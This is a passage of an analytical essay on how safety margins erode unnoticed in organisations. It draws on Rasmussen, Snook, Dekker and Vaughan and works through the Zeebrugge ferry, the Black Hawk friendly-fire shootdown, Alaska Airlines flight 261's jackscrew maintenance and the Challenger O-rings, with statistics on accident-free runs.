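Managers have no gauge for the safety margin, so they cannot see it shrinking and respond. Rasmussen argued that defence in depth, the usual way of protecting a hazardous system, tends to hide the loss of margin from the people causing it.

### How overlapping protections decay

Suppose the haulage firm has three protections against brake failure. Drivers check the brakes every morning, a mechanic inspects each lorry every week, and a sensor in the cab warns of low brake pressure. Each protection misses one dangerous fault in ten, independently of the others, so one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If the fleet develops one dangerous fault a month, the firm can expect a brake failure on the road about once in 83 years.

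The drivers then cut their check from 20 minutes to five and start to miss half the faults. The mechanic and the sensor still catch 99% of what the drivers miss, so there is probably no crash, and nobody has a reason to bring back the longer check.

The mechanic is short of time too. He knows that drivers look at the brakes every day and that the cab has a sensor, so he shortens his inspection and also begins to miss half the faults. The manager, who knows about both inspections, puts off replacing the old sensors until they are no more reliable than the inspections. All three decisions are locally rational, because each person counts on the other two protections working as designed.

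| Weakened protections | Faults that get past all three | Average time between brake failures | Chance of a failure within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 83 years | 1.2% |
| Drivers' check | 1 in 200 | 17 years | 6% |
| Drivers' check and mechanic's inspection | 1 in 40 | 3 years 4 months | 26% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 8 months | 80% |

The danger of a short check depends on what the others have done. If the mechanic and the sensor are working properly, a short check lets through four extra faults in every thousand. If both have deteriorated, it lets through 100 extra. The driver does the same check in both cases and cannot tell which one he is in. In Rasmussen's terms, the mechanic and the manager have moved the driver's safety boundary without telling him.

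Rasmussen concluded that overlapping defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time" when cost pressure dominates. The failure rates of the three protections can rise together, because a bad financial year gives everyone a reason to economise at once. This can happen even if one protection's misses are unrelated to another's, as designers assume when they multiply the three rates together.

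### The ferry at Zeebrugge

On 6 March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The official inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen, which reported in September 1987, gave the 188 deaths confirmed by then.

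The crew member who should have closed the ferry's doors was asleep in his cabin. Rasmussen's chart traces the accident back to decisions in six areas of work, several of them outside the ferry company.

| Area | What the chart records | What it contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel design | The stability analysis, and equipment that the shipyard added | Impaired stability |
| Cargo management | Truck companies' routine of carrying excess loads | Impaired stability |
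| Passenger management | Excess passenger numbers | Impaired stability |
| Harbour design | The berths at Calais and Zeebrugge | A changed docking procedure |
| Traffic scheduling | The Herald's transfer to Zeebrugge, and time pressure | A changed docking procedure and unsafe shortcuts |
| Vessel operation | The captain's planning and the crew's working patterns | Unsafe shortcuts |

These decisions affected one another at Zeebrugge. At high tide the harbour's ramp could not reach the ferry's upper vehicle deck, so the crew lowered the bow by pumping water into tanks there. The ship then left with its bow still low, which brought the open doorway closer to the sea. The engineers who designed the berth had no reason to think about this ferry's doors, and a clerk who let too many passengers board knew nothing about the tanks.

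Rasmussen argues that an investigator can easily reconstruct the combination afterwards, while people in separate departments "will not see the wood for the trees". To see it, each of them would have had to know the current state of protections that other departments controlled.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the chart than for others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’*, Sheen found that the Herald had left well over its maximum permitted weight, but that this did not trigger the disaster. The weight limit was a weakened protection, but exceeding it was perhaps not an important cause. The chart also has no dates or earlier measurements, so it cannot show how quickly the protections weakened.

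A ferry is also not the clearest example of defence in depth. Rasmussen listed the capsizing of such ferries among the accidents that people have to prevent at the source, because what follows depends too much on circumstances for designers to build barriers against it. Zeebrugge is stronger evidence that people in different places can depend on one another without knowing it than that a full set of overlapping protections decayed.

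### Charting decisions by level

Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed a more general chart, the AcciMap, which arranges the causes of an accident by who controlled them. It has six levels:

1. government policy and budgets
2. regulators and industry associations
3. local government
4. company planning
5. physical events and what people did
6. equipment and surroundings

In the AcciMap of the lorry that spilled oil into a drinking-water supply, an analyst can start from the ruptured tank and ask whether its design was effective, then move up to the supplier's design practice and concern with cost, and then to the design regulations. The analyst can also trace the state of the road to its maintenance, and the maintenance to a budget.

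Rasmussen used the AcciMap for the first step of his control analysis, identifying the decision-makers. Its weakness, shared by any method that starts from an accident, is that the analyst decides how far up to follow each causal line, so almost any public budget could appear at the top.

### Practical drift and the Black Hawks

Scott Snook's theory of practical drift explains how groups can lose track of one another's changes even where nobody is trying to make a profit. Planners write common rules for the rare moments when units depend closely on each other. Between those moments, each unit adapts the rules that get in the way of its own work, and nothing goes wrong because the other units are seldom around. Eventually the units have to depend on each other again, and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

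Snook developed the idea from an accident in northern Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces protected Kurdish refugees there. Air Force fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone, while Army Black Hawk helicopters carried supplies and officials. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawks and killed all 26 people on board. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey found several differences between the rules the two groups had been following.

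Written orders required fighters to search the zone before any allied aircraft entered it. But the Black Hawks had an official exemption because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, and nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The F-15 pilots arrived about an hour after the helicopters entered the zone and picked up a slow, low-flying aircraft on radar, which they had good reason to think could not be friendly.

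The F-15 pilots and the helicopter crews could not talk to each other by radio. The helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights to and from the zone, while the F-15s switched to the one for use inside it. The F-15s also had anti-jamming radios, which the Black Hawks lacked. The fighter pilots had orders to turn off the anti-jamming mode when talking to several other types of aircraft without it, but Black Hawks were not on the list.

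Aircraft entering the zone were also supposed to change their electronic identification code from 42 to 52. The Black Hawks had not, so the lead F-15 pilot's first check found no match. A second kind of check briefly showed a friendly response, then none. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the wrong code for the missing response. Congress's audit office, the GAO, rejected that explanation in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), and nobody has fully explained the failure.

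The two remaining protections were the radar plane controlling both flights and the F-15 pilots' visual check. The radar plane's crew knew that the helicopters were in the area, but although the lead pilot reported his contacts twice, the crew never told him that they might be friendly. Each F-15 pilot then made a single pass to identify the helicopters by sight, but was unlikely to see their markings at that speed and distance. The Black Hawks' extra fuel tanks made them look like Iraqi helicopters, and the pilots had trained on photographs that showed neither the tanks nor the view from above.

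Snook concluded, according to his publisher, Princeton University Press, that the people involved had behaved much as expected. The record supports this only in part. The Black Hawks had permission to enter before the search, and the operation's commander testified that staff had described the separate radio frequency to him as a safety measure, so some of the differences were not unofficial habits. In both cases somebody had changed one group's procedure without changing the other's.

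Some pilots also broke rules that they knew. Fighter pilots had to report any unidentified aircraft to a senior officer on the radar plane, who had the authority to stop an attack, but the F-15 pilots did not. A representative of the accident board told GAO that such reports "may not have been common practice". That sounds like practical drift, except that officials had noticed the lapse and tried to correct it. About a week earlier, the director of operations had reminded fighter pilots of the rule because F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. Officials also told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots was poor at the time, and that they saw no reason for the pilots' hurry to shoot.

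### Rules that arrive late

Leveson and colleagues say the radios were incompatible because the Army and the Air Force had developed their technology at different speeds. Rasmussen described the same problem between the levels of control, with technology changing fastest and legislation slowest.

When rules lag behind technology, the lag can hide a shrinking margin because a company may still be obeying every rule. Suppose regulators take eight years to write a rule for ferries and shipyards bring out a new design every four. By the time the rule takes effect, it describes ships two generations old. An inspector can confirm that the newest ferry complies with the rule and still not know whether the ferry is safe.

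Rasmussen used accidents to supertankers and ferries to map how this happened in shipping. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition weakened the influence of insurers and national administrations. Shipowners had influence over the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships, and neither group kept legislators properly informed. Shipyards relied on established practice although the technology was changing quickly, and captains who had learned on the job found their experience no longer fitted the ships.

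Regulators can shorten the lag by stating a general duty instead of detailed instructions. American law requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognised hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm, so an inspector can act before anyone has written a specific rule. Rasmussen reported that this duty had greatly strengthened regulators' ability to protect workers. But it doesn't help where protections have decayed unnoticed, because nobody has yet recognised the hazard.

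An accident can also speed up lawmaking. Shortly after Sheen's inquiry reported in July 1987, Britain's transport secretary promised new safety measures for cross-Channel ferries, including criminal penalties. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, lists a new Merchant Shipping Act in 1988 and eight sets of detailed regulations among the government's responses.

### The measuring channel

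Up-to-date rules do not help much if the people enforcing them cannot find out what is happening. Rasmussen remarked that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. A wrong measurement leads to a wrong correction. For example, a careful driver whose speedometer reads ten miles an hour too low will break the speed limit even if his brakes are good.

The Herald had nothing on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were closed. Someone had asked the company for indicator lights, and management replied, "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" The company did pay someone, but without the lights the captain knew only that the doors were supposed to be closed, not whether they were.

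An organisation can collect a lot of information and still have this problem. If the haulage firm counts signed check sheets, it will record 100% compliance before and after the drivers cut the check to five minutes. Rasmussen warned that information has to be comparable with the objective it serves, and he and Svedung wanted companies to compare their actual level of safety with an explicit target. For the brakes, that would mean recording how many faults the drivers find and how many they miss.

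Sometimes people see part of the danger, but reporting it changes nothing. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after 26 people had died. Like whoever asked for the lights on the Herald, these pilots saw a problem they could not fix themselves, and those who could have fixed it did not treat it as urgent.

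### Testing each protection separately

Rasmussen's argument predicts hidden decay only where nobody tests the protections individually. He acknowledged this when discussing nuclear power, where engineers cannot wait for meltdowns to learn how often they happen. They install several independent protections and assume that staff will check each one's failure rate while the plant is running. Three valves may almost never stick on the same day, but tests will soon reveal a single valve that sticks once in a hundred tries.

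The haulage firm could do something similar by secretly planting ten harmless imitation brake faults. Drivers who do the full check miss one fault in ten, so they have about a 1.3% chance of missing four or more of the ten. The chance is 83% for drivers who do the five-minute check. Ten tests would therefore probably reveal the shorter check. The accident record might not, because a firm that has weakened only this protection still has about a 55% chance of going ten years without a brake failure.

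With such tests, weakening a protection would have a visible effect, so the first step of the argument would no longer hold. The mechanic could also use them to check whether he could still rely on the drivers. Rasmussen proposed that plants use operating data in this way to keep a "live" risk analysis up to date, instead of relying on the analysis used to get the original design approved.

This also suggests a way to test the theory. If protections decay because nobody can see it happening, those that staff test regularly should decay less than untested ones in the same organisation under the same budget. Rasmussen's accident cases cannot settle this, because they offer no comparison of tested and untested protections under the same pressure.

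Testing costs money and does not remove the pressure to save it. A manager might announce the planted faults in advance, or plant only obvious ones. The results would look better, but he would learn less from them. Testing also helps only if someone acts on a bad result.

Testing protections individually can also miss a problem that arises only when they have to work together. Leveson and colleagues found that all the equipment in the Black Hawk case worked as intended, apart from the unexplained identification check. A technician could have tested and passed every radio, because the fault would appear only when an F-15 pilot and a Black Hawk pilot tried to talk to each other inside the zone.

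Joint tests like this disrupt more people's work, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of areas. The six areas in Rasmussen's Zeebrugge chart make 15 pairs, and the ferry capsized after decisions in more than two areas had combined.

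## How small reasonable steps add up

Dekker's main example of drift is the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261. A screw mechanism in the aircraft's tail wore out, and on 31 January 2000 the MD-83 dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. Mechanics greased the mechanism to slow the wear and measured the wear so that they could replace worn parts in time, but over about a decade the airline had lengthened the intervals between greasings and between measurements.

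### The jackscrew

The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at an aircraft's tail, tilts to keep the nose level. In an MD-83, a motor turns a long vertical screw, called a jackscrew, inside a nut held in the tail fin. The screw moves up or down through the nut and takes the front of the stabiliser with it. Dekker puts the load on the threads at about 5,000 pounds. The designers chose a harder metal for the screw so that only the nut would wear significantly.

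The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined the recovered parts. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), about 90% of the nut's thread had worn away before the rest sheared off, and the working part of the screw had no effective grease. The stabiliser jammed during the climb, and when the pilots later ran the motor, the jam broke and the aircraft dived. They regained control, but about ten minutes later the last parts holding the stabiliser gave way.

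The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* that the nut's two threads did not back each other up against wear. The mechanism still looked very safe. A Boeing manager testified that the threads of a new nut were more than 15 times as strong as they needed to be.

Mechanics measure the wear by pulling on the stabiliser and seeing how far the screw moves within the nut. In a new assembly, it moves at most 10 thousandths of an inch. If it moves more than 40 thousandths, or about a millimetre, the airline has to replace the assembly, which costs $80,000 according to the trade magazine AVM Mag.

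### The intervals, step by step

Dekker's account begins in the mid-1960s, when Douglas recommended greasing the jackscrew of its DC-9, the predecessor of the MD-80 series, every 300 to 350 flight hours. The ratios below compare each interval with the one before it.

| Date | Dekker: hours between lubrications | Ratio | NTSB: hours between lubrications | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original advice | 300–350 | – | 300–350 | – |
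| 1985 | 700 | 2.0–2.3 | 700 | 2.0–2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 500 | 0.7 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 1,600 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | 1.6 | About 2,550 | 1.6 |
| Overall | | 7.3–8.5 | | 7.3–8.5 |

In Dekker's version, each increase after 1985 adds between 20% and 60%, yet the last interval is at least seven times the first.

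The NTSB's figures for 1987 differ from Dekker's. Alaska Airlines had been greasing the jackscrew at every second "B check", a routine inspection. When it lengthened the time between B checks from 350 to 500 hours, it also moved the greasing to every B check, which shortened the greasing interval to 500 hours. Dekker apparently assumed that mechanics still greased the jackscrew at every second check. The airline then doubled the greasing interval the next year, so the interval grew less steadily than Dekker's series suggests.

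Douglas, not the airline, took the first step. It left the 300 to 350 hour interval out of its maintenance planning documents and recommended 600 to 900 hours. Alaska's 700-hour interval in 1985 therefore followed the advice of the time. The airline then lengthened its interval by a factor of 3.6 from 1985, or about five from its shortest interval, in 1987.

Dekker's series for the wear check needs a larger correction:

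| Date | Dekker: hours between wear checks | Ratio | NTSB: hours between wear checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,500 | – | None given | – |
| 1985 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 5,000 | – |
| 1988 | About 6,400 | 1.3 | About 6,400 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | About 9,550 | 1.5 | About 9,550 | 1.5 |
| Overall | | 3.8 | | 1.9 |

The 2,500 hours was the airline's interval for the "C check", a major inspection. In the programme that the FAA approved in 1985, mechanics measured the wear at every second C check, so the interval between measurements started at 5,000 hours. It then rose to 9,550 hours. The NTSB also made a mistake, describing this 91% increase as almost 200%.

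### Why nobody added up the steps

According to Dekker, small steps add up because people compare each change with the last accepted value instead of the original one. If a step causes no obvious trouble, it becomes the starting point for the next. Similarly, someone who sets the alarm five minutes later every week will be getting up about an hour later after three months.

The airline's rules also used the present interval as the baseline. Under a programme that the FAA authorised in 1995, Alaska could lengthen a periodic check by up to 10% of its present interval without asking for approval. Eight increases of 10% would more than double the interval, whereas a limit of 50% above the original interval would allow only four. The changes in the tables were all bigger than 10%, so this allowance does not explain them, but it shows that regulators can write the habit Dekker describes into a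 rule.

Many of the decisions concerned general inspection schedules rather than the jackscrew itself. From 1988 mechanics greased the jackscrew at every eighth "A check", a smaller routine inspection. When the airline extended the interval between A checks from 150 to 200 hours in 1994, it added 400 hours to the time between greasings. In 1996 the airline used the repair histories of five aircraft to justify a longer interval between C checks. Managers kept two other lubrication jobs at shorter intervals because of problems in those records, but they did not consider the wear check separately.

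The nut wears with use, but from 1988 the airline set the wear-check interval in months, so the flight hours between checks could also grow without any decision. The 1996 change took the interval from 26 months to 30, an increase of only 15%. But the NTSB's figures work out to about 318 flight hours a month per aircraft by then, up from about 246 in 1988. At that rate, the old 26-month interval already allowed nearly 8,300 hours between checks, above the manufacturer's limit of 7,000. Alaska was the only American airline that set no limit in flight hours for this check.

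The FAA accepted Alaska's longer lubrication interval of 2,550 hours in 1996 because it looked cautious next to the manufacturer's latest guidance, which allowed 3,600. That guidance had jumped from 600–900 hours to 3,600 in one step, when an industry group moved the job to the C check. The group did not consider the earlier recommendation, and nobody consulted the design engineers. This jump was the biggest increase in the history of the case, and it fits Dekker's account of committees and approvals better than his account of gradual change.

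Nobody had to keep the wear measurements either, as long as they were within limits. Mechanics had checked the accident aircraft in 1993 and 1995, but when they did so again in September 1997, they had no series of earlier readings for comparison. The first reading that month was 40 thousandths, which was the limit. At the expected rate of one thousandth per 1,000 flight hours, a nut of that age should have shown about 25 thousandths.

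The mechanic who took this reading later told investigators that he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old. The inspector working with him considered the wear right at the limit, with two years to go until the next check, and wrote an instruction to replace the nut. Three days later, the lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the instruction because 40 was within the limit, and ordered a new measurement. Five new readings were all about 33, and the aircraft went back into service.

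The lead mechanic's decision was locally rational if the nut kept wearing at the expected rate. The nut would then have lost only about another ten thousandths of an inch before its next check, and would still have been several times stronger than necessary. But it wore about 12 times faster than expected. The NTSB also found that the measurement could be off by up to 30 thousandths in either direction, and that tools like the one Alaska had made for the job sometimes read up to five thousandths too low.

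Dekker adds that longer intervals change what counts as an incident. He writes that missing a wear check at 2,500 hours might have been reportable before 1985 but was normal by 1996. The 2,500-hour figure is wrong, but his argument also works with 5,000 hours. When the accident aircraft crashed, it had flown almost 9,000 hours since its last wear check. Under the 1985 schedule, the next check would have been nearly 4,000 hours overdue, but under the schedule in force it was not due until March.

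### Normal work or warning signs

Dekker concludes more broadly that in very safe industries such as Western commercial aviation, "incidents do not precede accidents. Normal work does." He therefore doubts that collecting more incident reports will make these industries much safer.

His best evidence is how mechanics greased the jackscrew. At San Francisco they often worked outdoors at night, sometimes in rain, from the basket of a lift truck. They reached the mechanism through two small panels, and a hand in the opening blocked the view. The mechanic who did the last lubrication wore a head lamp. These conditions made mistakes more likely, but nobody would report them as an incident because they were normal for the job.

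The claim is too strong for the jackscrew itself, because there had been warnings. In 1967 Douglas described six nuts that had worn about six or seven times faster than expected. In 1984 the manufacturer told airlines about three more worn assemblies and blamed poor lubrication. After another case in 1990, it sent a letter in September 1991 repeating its advice to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours. The NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department had received the letter. The airline was greasing every 1,200 hours at the time, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600.

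The same letter also reported a somewhat reassuring survey. Airlines flying the older DC-9 greased the jackscrew every 1,329 hours on average, and MD-80 operators every 804, yet the DC-9 nuts wore slightly more slowly. A few badly worn nuts may not have shown up in the averages, but a manager could reasonably have concluded that longer intervals did little harm. Alaska's case therefore supports the claim that people can discount warnings better than it supports the claim that there were no warnings.

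### Dekker's five features of drift

In his 2011 book, Dekker generalised from cases like this one. *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a reader's notes on the book, lists five features of drift.

Scarcity and competition push an organisation to use up its safety margin. John Goglia, an NTSB board member, wrote that Alaska Airlines had expanded rapidly to become more profitable, and that pressure to keep aircraft on schedule had strained its maintenance bases. During the 1997 inspection, one shift's notes included "continue parts ordering (PANIC)".

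Drift happens in small steps. Each one is close to what people already accept, so it attracts little attention, and its apparent success helps to justify the next one.

Complex systems are sensitive to their starting conditions, so a minor early decision can have large effects much later. Dekker notes that the DC-8, an earlier Douglas airliner, had two jackscrews, while the DC-9 had one. Having only one mattered little while mechanics greased it often, but it left nothing to hold the stabiliser if the nut's threads failed.

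Unruly technology behaves in service in ways its makers did not predict. Douglas designed the jackscrew to last 30,000 hours, but within about a year of the DC-9 entering service, the company received reports of rapid wear. It changed how it made the screw and introduced the wear check, so the maintenance rules were partly a response to problems it had not predicted.

Finally, the protective structure, meaning the regulators, committees and procedures that are supposed to keep the system safe, can contribute to drift because it is under similar pressures. In November 1999, 11 weeks before Flight 261 crashed, a supervisor at the FAA office responsible for Alaska Airlines warned his superiors that staff shortages were about to reduce surveillance and had raised the risk of an accident at the airline.

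These features describe the Alaska case well, but they are too general to distinguish it from others. Most airlines face competition, change their procedures in small steps and use equipment that sometimes behaves unexpectedly.

### Drift or bad maintenance

The NTSB named Alaska's insufficient lubrication of the jackscrew as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were the two longer intervals, the FAA's approval of them, and a design with nothing to prevent disaster if the threads failed. It also found "widespread systemic deficiencies" in the airline's maintenance and several years of deficient FAA oversight. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* likewise attributed the accident to poor lubrication combined with the airline's longer wear-check interval.

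Dekker's objection that such lists of faults explain little is only partly fair here, because the NTSB also examined how the industry revised its intervals. It found that the process did not require an engineering analysis of each task. It recommended that the FAA review intervals for critical parts against the original designers' assumptions, which would mean comparing each interval with the original one instead of the previous one.

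Dekker also mocked the NTSB for relying on maintenance as a last resort after showing at length that maintenance had failed. But the NTSB recommended relying on maintenance only where no practicable redesign existed. For the jackscrew, it wanted the FAA to look for a design in which stripped threads would not be fatal.

The two accounts agree that longer intervals helped cause the crash, but they disagree about whether people were doing normal work or falling short of existing standards. Dekker wrote of the wear-check extensions, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." Nothing in the record shows that either extension was illegal. The FAA approved the 1996 extension. The 1988 extension also needed FAA approval, but investigators found no information about how the airline had justified it.

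The sentence is wrong as a description of the whole accident. The airline's own schedule required mechanics to grease the jackscrew in September 1999. They recorded the job as done, but four months later investigators found dried-up grease blocking the passage into the nut. The mechanic responsible thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing estimated 4.5 hours of work. The general instructions required checking that grease came out of the top of the nut, and he could not remember doing so. The NTSB concluded that mechanics had also missed or botched at least one earlier lubrication.

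The airline also breached its own procedures in 1997 by changing the type of grease without the required internal approvals, although tests showed that the new grease did not cause the wear. After the crash, FAA inspectors found that three senior posts required by law, including director of safety, were vacant. They also found that the maintenance manual did not describe how staff actually worked, which resembles Snook's practical drift.

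The FAA's inspectors described Alaska's on-the-job training as informal, with no set subjects or criteria for passing, and nobody had to inspect a lubrication after the mechanic signed for it. A mechanic could therefore do the job badly for years as part of normal work, without intending to break a rule. This supports Dekker's view that the crash could happen without unusually reckless people, but not his claim that everyone followed the rules.

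The longer intervals made lubrication mistakes more dangerous. On the 1985 schedule, a mechanic who missed one lubrication left the nut without fresh grease for 1,400 hours. By 1996 the gap would have been about 5,100 hours. Yet the longer interval was not dangerous by itself, since only three of Alaska's 34 MD-80s had badly worn nuts. The NTSB concluded that grease lasted the full eight months when mechanics applied it properly.

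The wear check should have caught the problem. If Alaska had kept to the manufacturer's flight-hour limit, mechanics would have measured the nut again at least 1,800 hours before the crash, and under the 1985 schedule almost 4,000 hours before it. At the average rate of wear, the reading would then have been over 90 thousandths, more than twice the wear limit.

Goglia called the crash a "maintenance accident" and thought it could not have happened if any of the people responsible for the jackscrew had done their job conscientiously. He added that one diligent major airline had never seen a jackscrew wear seriously. That airline presumably also wanted to save money, so anyone who attributes the crash to drift has to explain why Alaska drifted and the other airline did not.

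## How a run without accidents is mistaken for proof of safety

When the Alaska Airlines MD-83 left the maintenance base in 1997 with its worn nut still in place, the night shift recorded the departure in its notes and added "So far so good", a line Dekker quotes from the investigation. The aircraft flew for more than two years without an accident before it crashed.

Dekker calls the underlying problem a feedback imbalance. An airline that greases a part half as often soon knows how many hours of work it has saved. It has no measure of the safety it gave up, and any harm may be years away. Each safe landing seems to confirm that the change did not reduce safety. Dekker borrows a remark from the writer William Langewiesche that Murphy's law is wrong because everything that can go wrong usually goes right, and then people draw the wrong conclusion.

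A safe landing is still some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much.

### What 24 successful flights can show

Before the space shuttle Challenger took off on 28 January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. Suppose that every flight had the same chance of disaster, p, and that one flight's outcome had no effect on another's. The chance of n flights in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest value they cannot reject:

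p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 flights this upper bound is 11.7%, so the record was compatible with a fatal accident rate of more than one flight in nine. For a long run of n flights, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The same formula gives the chance of a perfect record for shuttles of different safety:

| True chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a disaster |
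|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

A manager who believed the risk was 1 in 1,000 and an engineer who feared it was 1 in 100 would both have expected the record they saw, so that record was little help in deciding who was right.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving vehicles, explains that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People easily misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound. To calculate that probability, an analyst also needs a prior, meaning how likely each failure rate seemed before the trials began. With only 24 flights, two analysts who start from different priors can reach very different answers.

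Evidence about rare failures accumulates slowly. It takes 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 trials. A Bayesian formula in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* gives nearly the same number, 297. A single failure raises the requirement to 472.

These figures also assume that the trials are independent. If the haulage firm's lorries go down the hill 300 times in one dry summer, the firm learns almost nothing about braking on a wet road. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem for software in nuclear plants and vehicles by working out the least confidence an assessor should have after a given number of runs.

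### When the successes came from safer conditions

Drift undermines another assumption, that p stays the same. Suppose the haulage firm, with its one dangerous brake fault a month, goes ten years without a brake failure while only the drivers' check is weakened. None of the 120 faults gets through, so the upper bound is about 2.5% per fault, but that bound applies only to the way the firm worked during those years. Once the mechanic's inspection and the sensors have deteriorated too, one fault in eight gets through, which is 12.5%, or five times the upper bound.

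A strict analyst would count only the faults since the last change as trials. In the three months since then, there have been three faults and no crashes, which puts the upper bound on the chance that a fault causes a crash at 63%. A firm that relaxes something every quarter would never get that figure below 63%, however many years it had gone without a crash.

Some changes, such as giving the drivers new gloves, are too trivial to invalidate ten years of evidence. Deciding which changes are trivial requires knowing how the brakes and inspections work, which a list of accident-free months doesn't show.

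### The O-rings on Challenger

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, although the design did not allow for any erosion. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, found a cause that seemed limited to that joint. They then estimated how much erosion a ring could survive and judged that the damage had been well within that limit.

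In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan followed the same sequence through the next four years. Engineers found damage, explained it and accepted it as a tolerable risk. That damage then became part of the experience they used to judge the next flight. In 1985 gas got past one of the main rings and eroded the backup ring behind it. This would have alarmed anyone who compared it with the original design, but it was a smaller departure from what engineers had already accepted, and the shuttle kept flying.

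Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that NASA's repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA treated the shuttle as operational when it was really experimental, with anomalies on many parts on every mission, so the eroded O-rings did not stand out.

Counting damaged O-rings instead of lost shuttles would have revealed a warning in the 24 flights before the Challenger accident. If only lost shuttles are counted, a flight with burned rings is as much a success as one with undamaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident sorted the flights by joint temperature at launch. The rings showed heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

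On the evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged them. There had also been damage on a warm launch, and the engineers had not compared the flights with damage to those without it, so their case about the cold looked weak. According to Columbia Magazine, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Thiokol's managers then met privately and withdrew the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas preflight reviews normally required proof that it was safe.

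With only 24 flights as evidence, neither side could prove its case, so the side that had to supply proof was going to lose. Reversing the burden of proof therefore decided the outcome. Under the usual rule, which required proof that a launch was safe, the doubt would have kept Challenger on the ground.

Seventeen years later NASA made the same reversal during Columbia's last flight, after insulating foam struck the wing. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) quotes the accident board's finding that managers required engineers to produce evidence that the shuttle was unsafe.

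### Culture or power

Vaughan had expected to find deliberate rule-breaking, in which people know they are doing something forbidden or dangerous and do it anyway. But in a passage quoted by SuperSummary, she writes that "what I thought were rule violations were actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". The US health agency AHRQ highlights two causes besides schedule pressure from her *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005). Groups held scattered pieces of knowledge that they did not share, and people minimised or explained away test results they did not want.

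Charles Perrow discusses Challenger in an afterword to a later edition of *Normal Accidents* and emphasizes power and managerial pressure rather than culture. This is a serious objection, especially for the evening before the launch. The engineers who knew the O-rings best did not regard launching in freezing weather as normal. They objected, and people with authority over them overruled them. Calling the result a product of culture risks hiding who made the decision and whose interests it served.

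The best reply is that nobody had to overrule the engineers during the previous four years, because they had examined the damage themselves and repeatedly recommended flying. Vaughan also accounts for pressure, describing a "culture of production" at NASA in which businesslike efficiency and deference to the hierarchy had become part of doing the job well. An engineer who has absorbed those expectations may accept a damaged O-ring without any manager asking him to.

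This reply works for the years before 1986 but much less well for the final meeting. Normalization explains why NASA was still flying with a joint it knew was faulty, and why the engineers' earlier approvals weakened their objection, but their managers' authority better explains why the objection failed.

### How luck makes a decision look better

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) used experiments to test whether people in general treat a lucky escape as a success, which a single accident cannot show. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure.

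In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a success and after a near miss, in which good luck had saved the mission, but significantly differently after a failure.

Across a second set of experiments, people who had information about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. In one experiment, all the participants saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses.

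A run without accidents can be some evidence of safety. If nobody knows how strong a bridge is, each lorry that crosses safely is a reason to think it a little stronger. Dillon and Tinsley examined whether this kind of reasoning explains why people feel safer after a near miss, and concluded that it did not fit well. Their participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

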